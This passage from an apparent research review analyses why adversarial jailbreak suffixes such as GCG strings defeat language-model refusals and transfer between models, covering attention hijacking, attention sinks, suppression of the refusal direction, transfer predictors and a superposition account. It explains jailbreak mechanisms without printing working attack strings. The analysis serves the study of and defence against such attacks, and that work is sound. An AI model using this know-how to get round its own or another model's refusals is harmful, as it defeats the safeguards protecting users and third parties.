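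Another abstract of the same paper reports that the attacks are similar in meaning to the outputs they induce. That is closer to a claim about data, since words that occur together in ordinary text could help make a particular output likely. But such an association mostly concerns the topic of the reply, and doesn't show that anything in the string appeared with answers rather than refusals in training.

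To test that, a researcher could find which parts of a suffix weaken the refusal direction, check whether the same parts weaken it in ordinary requests, and then count how often they accompany answers and refusals in the tuning data. This could be done with the OLMo models, whose tuning data is public. If the parts have no effect outside the suffix, or occur equally often with answers and refusals, the structured change inside the model probably has an accidental cause, such as interference between features.

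### How the suffix displaces the request

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, extends the attention result to the 1,200 GCG suffixes made for Gemma-2-2B. The strongest of these worked on 20% to 60% of the 741 harmful requests tested.

To locate the suffix's effect, the team took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to different later parts of the text. The effect depended most on the few tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the reply. When the suffix could not influence those tokens, the jailbreaks almost always failed, whereas blocking its influence on the reply itself only occasionally stopped them. Even when the researchers had already started the reply with an agreeing phrase, blocking the path to the inserted tokens defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes, so the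 suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening.

The team also measured how much of the information that reaches the last of those tokens comes from the suffix. Let y be everything that attention brings to that token in a given layer, and c the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's share is

D = ⟨c, y⟩ / ‖y‖²,

where ⟨c, y⟩ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖y‖² does the same for y with itself. The shares of all the earlier tokens add up to 1. For example, if the request contributes (1, 0) and the suffix (3, 1), then y = (4, 1). The suffix's share is 13/17, or about 76%, and the request's is 4/17, or about 24%.

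GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other suffixes tested, which included random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, the request contributed almost nothing. More universal suffixes dominated more strongly.

The formatting instructions in the style experiments are readable cues that also appear in ordinary requests, and they don't displace the request in this way. A readable style can act as a jailbreak, but the average GCG suffix seems to do something more unusual. Such strong dominance was rare even among suffixes that contributed heavily in harmless requests. This makes it harder to see GCG suffixes as strong versions of ordinary cues, though a cue in the training data could still be what draws the attention.

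*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at ICML 2026, connects the two lines of evidence. An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionate attention from later tokens. Punctuation and the marker at the start of a text often become sinks in ordinary use, and the tokens in jailbreak suffixes tend to become sinks too. Weakening the influence of these suffix tokens reduced attack success across several models and several kinds of suffix attack, by up to 84%. The paper attributes the effect to the sinks suppressing the refusal direction a little more at each layer.

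Sinks occur in many language models, apparently because of how attention works. If suffixes exploit sinks, they may be exploiting a weakness of the architecture rather than a predictive pattern in the data or an accident of one network. Such a weakness would let suffixes transfer between models trained on quite different text, but a new model would learn nothing useful from the strings.

### One mechanism or several?

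If every jailbreak suppressed refusal in the same way, an internal signal that predicts the success of one kind of attack should also predict the success of others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 attempts, applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (35 times 300 is 10,500, so the total may include the 300 requests without an attack.) They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

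The probes predicted whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed with more than 80% accuracy on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two, when the test attempts used methods from the training set. The team then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn and tested the probes on it. Accuracy often fell below chance, and the average was usually under 70%. The exception was a Mistral model without safety tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features and that no single feature is universal.

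Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between a model's activations on a request with the jailbreak and on the same request without it. In four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The jailbreak vectors were much less similar to two control vectors, one from translating requests into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak, and one representing happiness.

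The vectors also blocked one another's jailbreaks. The researchers subtracted a jailbreak vector, usually one from another type, while the model processed attacks that had previously succeeded. On the three models where they could build a GCG vector, subtracting it stopped every test attack. To check whether the part the vectors shared was a weaker signal for harm, they repeated the experiment after removing each vector's component along a harmfulness direction, which they had found much as Arditi and colleagues found theirs. The table shows the average share of attacks that still succeeded.

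| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The right comparison for the middle column is a random vector of the same size, which already stopped about a third of the attacks or more, probably because it adds noise. For Vicuna 13B, removing the harmfulness part from the vectors eliminated most of their advantage over noise. For MPT 7B, removing it eliminated almost none of the advantage, so something else must be shared in that model, or the team's harmfulness direction missed much of the model's signal for harm. Jailbreaks that weakened the harmfulness signal more also did not consistently succeed more often.

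Some similarity between the vectors is expected, because each one compares prompts that the model mostly answers with prompts that it mostly refuses, and so contains the difference between answering and refusing. Subtracting any of them pushes the model toward refusal, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that this makes models refuse even questions about yoga. The subtraction also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge by up to 16 percentage points, compared with at most 2.8 for the Vicuna models and MPT.

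The probe experiment may instead exaggerate how much jailbreaks differ. Because some attack methods succeed more often than others, a probe could predict success partly by detecting which method was used. Such a probe would do badly on a new method even if every jailbreak had the same final effect on refusal.

A plausible reading of both studies is that personas, translations and GCG suffixes are very different inputs that all weaken refusal to some extent when they succeed. If so, evidence about this shared effect can't settle whether GCG suffixes start from a pattern in the data, and evidence about handwritten jailbreaks may not apply to GCG suffixes at all.

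### What predicts whether a suffix works elsewhere

The suffix-transfer study by Ball and colleagues put numbers on the role of the refusal direction. They defined the push of a suffix as

push = ⟨a, r⟩ − ⟨a′, r⟩,

where a is the model's activation on a request alone, a′ the activation on the request with the suffix, and r the refusal direction. A large push means that the suffix moved the model far away from refusal. They also measured how strongly each request activated the refusal direction without a suffix, and how far the suffix moved the activations in all other directions.

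Each model had 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 requests. Trying every suffix on the other 99 requests gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. A logistic regression then predicted which pairs were successful jailbreaks. Its coefficients show how the log-odds of success change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
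|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal direction without a suffix | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Movement in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 3.05 means that one standard deviation more push multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21. If a suffix had a 2% chance of working on some request in Qwen, that increase would raise it to about 30%. In Llama 3.2, the same increase would raise a 2% chance to under 6%. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more. Vicuna's requests also varied most in how strongly they activated the refusal direction.

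Together, the three measures accounted for 19% to 69% of the variation in the outcome, depending on the model, while similarity in meaning between the original and new requests accounted for less than 5%.

The study measures the push away from refusal on the same request whose outcome the push predicts, after the suffix has acted. The push is therefore an early stage of the success rather than an independent cause of it. The study shows that suffixes transfer mainly by moving the model away from refusal, but it does not explain why some strings move it so far.

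### Do similar models share their weaknesses?

Ilyas and colleagues predicted that adversarial images would transfer best between networks that learn the same features. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a similar pattern in language models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, tested them on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and sampled ten replies to each attack.

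The similarity of two models was measured using 10,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt's neighbours in a model are the 100 other prompts that the model represents most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs they have in common, divided by the number found in at least one of them. This compares which prompts each model represents similarly, not the representations themselves, so it works for networks of different sizes.

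An attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models were similar. Attacks never transferred poorly between very similar models, though they also transferred well between some dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the team made models more alike by distillation. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the replies that a "teacher" from another family gave to harmless requests, and added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. In the clearest case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that the two models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, and so did new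 suffixes made on the student, although the teacher had supplied no replies to harmful requests.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, presents this as evidence that transfer comes from shared representations "rather than incidental flaws". The experiment does make that more likely, but the student learned from the teacher's text, so distillation also gave the two models shared training data. And the researchers counted transfer only for attacks that were strong on the student. If the extra refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, only the more powerful attacks would have remained, and those might work better on any model. Testing the same attacks on a third, unrelated model would show whether that happened.

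The ICLR version adds that persona-based jailbreaks transfer much more often than cipher-based ones. It takes this as a sign that natural language exploits shared representations, while ciphers exploit quirks. But a cipher attack can also fail because the second model can't read the cipher. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave mostly unclear replies to Wei and colleagues' encoded requests. GCG suffixes are neither natural language nor a cipher, so this comparison doesn't show whether they exploit shared representations or quirks.

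*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, in a simple setting, that two networks can compute the same outputs from the same inputs with different internal representations, and that attacks on the inputs then transfer while attacks on the representations don't. Suppose model A has two activations and outputs 3 times the first, while model B stores the same activations in the opposite order and outputs 3 times the second. Any text that changes A's output changes B's in the same way. But subtracting 1 from each model's first activation lowers A's output by 3 and doesn't change B's.

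The paper also reports attacks on language models' representations that jailbroke the model they were made for but failed on others. Embedding suffixes should fail to transfer too, since they are vectors in one model's own format. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that attacks on representations can transfer when the models' internal geometries are aligned. Token suffixes are text, which any model can take as input, so they can transfer only if models respond to text in similar ways. The neighbour measure is a reasonable proxy for that because it does not depend on how each network arranges its activations.

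### Shared data or shared representations?

These explanations overlap, since training on similar text is one of the main reasons models would develop similar representations, as may have happened with Vicuna and ChatGPT. Angell and colleagues found that distilling within a family barely changed similarity. They suggest the models were already similar because smaller models in a family often learn from larger ones or from the same data.

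Shared representations are currently the better predictor of transfer, because researchers can measure them even when a model's training data are secret, and because suffixes transferred more after the similarity between models' representations was increased. Shared data probably explain much of that similarity, but nobody has separated the effect of shared data from that of shared representations. To do so, researchers could train models of one design on different text and models of different designs on the same text, then compare how suffixes transfer within each set.

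Neither account explains why suffixes transfer better in one direction than the other between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, or among the Pythia models, because sharing and the neighbour measure are both symmetrical. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, which hides such differences. The explanation must also include how firmly the second model refuses and how strong an attack has to be to work on the first.

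### Does patchy transfer favour bugs?

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested optimized suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. The 2024 preprint was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, where "universal" refers to transfer between models, not success across requests. They also found that models safety-trained with preference optimization, which uses people's choices between two replies, were extremely hard to jailbreak, much harder than models trained only on example replies.

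That conflicts with the success rates of 84% to 88% that Zou and colleagues reported on Llama 2, a model that Arditi and colleagues list as preference-optimized. Differences in the judge and in search effort could explain some of the gap. But Meade and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the high transfer rates from 2023 are typical.

We would expect patchy transfer if many suffixes exploited accidents of single networks, but also if they exploited patterns shared by models that differ in how firmly they refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 3. A harmful request produces a signal of 5 in model A and 8 in model B, and a suffix lowers both by 3. Model A then complies at 2, while model B still refuses at 5. Measured by attack success rate, the suffix fails to transfer, although it had the same effect on both models' refusal signals.

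A suffix can also fail to transfer because of how it was found. GCG only has to succeed on the model it runs on, so a suffix may combine a shared pattern with tokens that matter only on that model, as one of Wallace and colleagues' triggers seemed to do. On a second model, the shared pattern can still have an effect but be too weak for the suffix to succeed.

Successful transfer is therefore stronger evidence against bugs specific to one model than failed transfer is against features. Nakkiran's deliberately built bugs rarely fooled a new network, while a set of suffixes from open models succeeded on nearly half of the requests to GPT-4. A bug specific to one network would not transfer that well. But a weakness common to all networks of this kind could, and attention sinks may be one such weakness, so even good transfer does not show that a suffix exploits a pattern in the training data.

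When a suffix developed on one model fails to jailbreak a second, researchers could learn more by measuring how much it weakens the second model's refusal instead of only recording the failure. A suffix that weakens refusal more than random text of the same length does would be acting on something the two models share, while one with no greater effect than random text would be specific to the model it came from.

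## Does superposition explain the findings better?

Shared representations help explain why a suffix that works on one model often works on another, but not why a line of junk weakens refusal in the first place. One possible explanation is that the attack activates many features that have little to do with its target but that each overlap slightly with it inside the network. Each feature may be useful, and the attack exploits only the overlap. This explanation requires neither a predictive pattern in the attack nor an accident of a single network.

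### How features interfere

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with n activations can have only n directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network can store far more than n features if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

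Suppose feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, scaled to length 1. The layer's activations are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network measures how far the activations extend along vⱼ:

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

The first term is the feature's own activation. The rest is interference from the other features, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with j, vᵢ · vⱼ. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so the interference is small, and the network can ignore readings below some threshold.

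In an invented example, a network treats a target feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.3, and 40 other features each overlap with the target by 0.05. An ordinary input that fully activates three of them adds 0.15 to the reading, which is below the threshold. An attacker who activates all 40 at a strength of 0.25 adds only 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 through each, but 0.5 in total. The network then treats the target as present, although nothing in the input activated it directly. Random noise would rarely do this, because real overlaps have mixed signs and random changes mostly cancel out.

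Whether this is the attacker's best option depends on how the change is limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.25, activating the target directly adds 0.25, half as much as the interference does. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the 40 small changes have a length of 0.25 × √40, or about 1.58, while raising the target directly by 0.5 has the same effect with a length of only 0.5. Under that limit, combining direct activation with the 40 overlaps makes the best attack only about 5% stronger than direct activation alone. With 4,000 such features, it would be more than three times as strong. Interference therefore matters most when many features overlap with the target or when the limit allows many small changes at once.

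### Toy networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress feature values through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. Without superposition, the weights connecting the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap between features, not the limit on an attack. An attacker can use each small entry to change the output. More training data would not remove these entries, because superposition is the best solution when features are sparse.

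Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks with a norm up to a tenth of the average input's. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the company Goodfire, makes the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units, on data of varying sparsity, because sparser features produce more superposition. The networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. However, vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount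 of superposition.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the trend look weaker than it is. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, this adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Attacks activated many interfering features in the ordinary network but few in the robust one.

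Elhage and colleagues had also found that adversarial training reduced superposition in their networks, but removing it completely required attacks with a norm 80% as large as the input's.

### Measuring superposition in a real network

In a toy network, the researchers choose the features and can calculate every overlap. Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so superposition can only be estimated indirectly. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a long list.

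Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been adversarially trained to different strengths. For a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because crowded features should be harder to separate and they could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training also makes a network less likely to use fine detail, so its activations might vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, however much its features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also point to untested confounds in this measure.

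Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many features at once, but any unusual image might also activate more features. Random noise of the same size as the attack would be a useful control.

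A different measure gave a less convenient answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Two features with equal shares give F = 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give F ≈ 1.4. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which correlated at 0.94 with the true amount in toy networks. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower F. Adversarial training did lower F for complex tasks or small networks, but for simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, F could rise while robustness improved.

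Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis. It may not refute the hypothesis altogether, because a network with spare neurons can add features without making them overlap, and F doesn't measure overlap directly. But Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of tool and found a different effect of adversarial training, so we can't yet tell from either group's measure how much superposition contributes in real networks.

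### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer of a classifier, where they could read each class's direction from the weights.

They first built a synthetic task in which each input contains separate pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. This let them recalculate the correct label after every attack and discard attacks that had changed it. The network had to pass the evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes, which forced the class directions to overlap.

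For a fixed Euclidean length, the change that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where Wₑ is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions of the two classes. In this task, the evidence for any third class changes in proportion to that class's overlap with wₖ − wⱼ.

The paper gives an example with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, its dot product with that push is zero, and the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the dot product is −√2, and the attack strongly reduces the evidence for class 3, even though it is neither the source nor the target. That change would look arbitrary to a person.

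Attacks found by following gradients closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. But the formula behind the predictions applies to a linear network whether or not its class directions overlap, so these figures mostly confirm that the search finds nearly the best attack. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

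The control experiments are better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions settled at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs. In a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

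Whether an attack transferred depended on how similarly the two networks had arranged their classes, and in this task the data determined that arrangement. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

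### Results in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. An attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car also made "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely, as the overlaps between those class directions predicted. The table shows how the results changed with the layer's width. "Predicted side effects" is the correlation between the predicted and observed effects on classes other than the source and target. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255.

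| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap of class directions | Predicted side effects | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The third column supports the idea that overlap affects what an attack does. The same trend appeared in two other network designs, and in classifiers without a narrow layer when the training method compressed their representations into fewer effective dimensions.

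The last column is a problem for the stronger claim that overlap causes the vulnerability. Average overlap fell by about 80% as the layer widened, yet accuracy under attack hardly improved. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that vulnerability isn't simply a result of low capacity, since accuracy on images with ordinary blur or noise did improve with width. That is reasonable, but the classifier was also about as easy to fool when its class directions barely overlapped as when they overlapped much more. Interference in earlier layers might explain this, but the experiment didn't measure it.

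Such results are consistent with the paper's conclusion, which is only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in many networks that may be something other than superposition.

### Neither a predictive pattern nor a bug

If an attack works through interference, the change it makes need not predict anything in the data. In the example with 40 features, each feature may be a useful sign of something unrelated to the target, and the target feature is useful too. The attack therefore works through features that are individually useful but meaningless in that combination.

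Interference doesn't fit the usual meaning of "bug" in this debate either, since a bug is a flaw of one network and interference can be common to many, if correlations in their training data lead them to arrange features in similar ways. Robustness would then depend on the network as well as the data. Stevinson and colleagues write that the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it away from the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in one that doesn't.

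The definitions in Ilyas et al. don't clearly separate non-robust features from interference. A network's reading of a target feature usually predicts the label, and an attacker can reverse it, so the reading counts as a useful, non-robust feature even if interference is the only reason it is fragile. Goh describes a similar case, in which a feature mixes a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one.

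### What should a network learn from relabelled images?

On the data-feature account, new networks learned from relabelled adversarial images because the alterations contained patterns that also predict the labels of real photographs. Interference alone does not guarantee that the alterations contain such patterns. Suppose the alteration for "deer" activates 40 features that have nothing to do with deer. A new network would learn to associate those features with the label, which would not help it recognise a real deer.

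Gorton and Lewis suggest that the new networks succeed because adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits". They give this explanation one line in a table and do not test it. Elhage and colleagues' weights, (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), show one way it could be true. The largest entry belongs to the target feature, so the best attack under a Euclidean limit includes some true evidence for the target along with the interference. A new network could learn from that evidence. But it would then be learning from a predictive pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues said, and superposition would explain only why the attack also contains so much interference.

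A new network might also arrange its features as the old one did, so that activating the 40 features would already activate its deer feature. Training could then strengthen the link between that feature and the label. If so, networks that arrange their features like the old one should learn more from the relabelled images than networks that don't. On the data-feature account, any network able to pick up the pattern should learn it. Both accounts fit the finding that network designs that learn more from the images are also easier to fool with transferred attacks.

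Superposition gives a natural explanation of Nakkiran's non-transferring images. They could exploit overlaps between features that are peculiar to one network. Other networks, with different overlaps, would neither make the same mistake nor learn anything useful from the images. Ordinary attacks are harder for superposition to explain because they do transfer. Superposition seems to complement the data-feature account of the relabelled images more than it replaces it.

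### What would it predict for suffixes?

In a language model, the obvious target is the refusal direction. Each token in a suffix might activate features that point slightly against that direction, and enough of them could cancel the signal from a harmful request. For example, if a request measures 3 along the refusal direction and the model refuses at 1 or above, 25 tokens that each lower the measurement by 0.1 would bring it to 0.5, and the model would answer. The tokens could have this effect even if they never accompanied answers in the training data and don't mean anything like "comply".

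Language models certainly have more features than dimensions in at least one place. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using activations with 4,096 dimensions. Superposition would explain why suffixes look like junk and why models with similar representations share weaknesses.

However, superposition may not explain most suffixes. An image attack has to work through tiny changes, so adding up many small overlaps is efficient. A suffix can contain any tokens and activate features at full strength, so the search may find a more direct method. GCG suffixes also draw the model's attention away from the request. This needs a separate explanation, because the readout formula describes sums within one layer, not how the model distributes attention across tokens.

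Counting how often each part of a suffix appears with answers and with refusals in the tuning data would also help distinguish the accounts. If superposition explains the suffixes, the parts that weaken refusal need not appear more often with answers than with refusals. Their effect should instead depend on how much the features they activate overlap with the refusal direction.

This test could still be ambiguous, because training data influence how features overlap. If features that often accompany answers come to point away from refusal, a researcher who measures only the overlap will see interference, while one who counts words in the tuning data will see a predictive pattern. Researchers need to make both measurements on the same suffixes.

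### The nearest evidence in language models

No published study appears to have tested whether jailbreak suffixes work through superposition, so extending this explanation from images to suffixes is a conjecture. Stevinson and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold for large models.

The nearest experiment is in *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. When the researchers strengthened one feature in a pair, the model's next-word predictions moved toward the other. The shift was larger for pairs with greater overlap, even after they accounted for similarity in meaning. Interventions based on overlaps that both small models shared also affected larger chat models, including Llama 3.1 70B.

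This supports two parts of the argument, that activating an unrelated feature can influence a target and that different models share some interference. But the study measured shifts in next-word predictions, not refusals. A second method, which steered the models with gradients from particular tokens, had effects about ten times as large, but these depended much less on the amount of overlap. Steering with the target's own tokens even worked less well than steering with tokens from unrelated features. Something besides simple overlap must be involved in this method. Another language model also wrote the feature descriptions, so some "unrelated" pairs may be connected in the training text in ways the descriptions missed.

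A more direct test would be to reduce the overlap between features in a chat model and measure whether suffixes become less effective. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) reports that a language model can be fine-tuned to use nearly perpendicular features without losing performance on the chosen task, but leaves open whether this would reduce adversarial vulnerability. Since fine-tuning alone can weaken refusals, the altered model should be compared with a copy fine-tuned on the same data without the constraint that features be nearly perpendicular. Researchers would also need to search for new suffixes on each model, since old ones might fail on the altered model only because they were made for a different arrangement of features.
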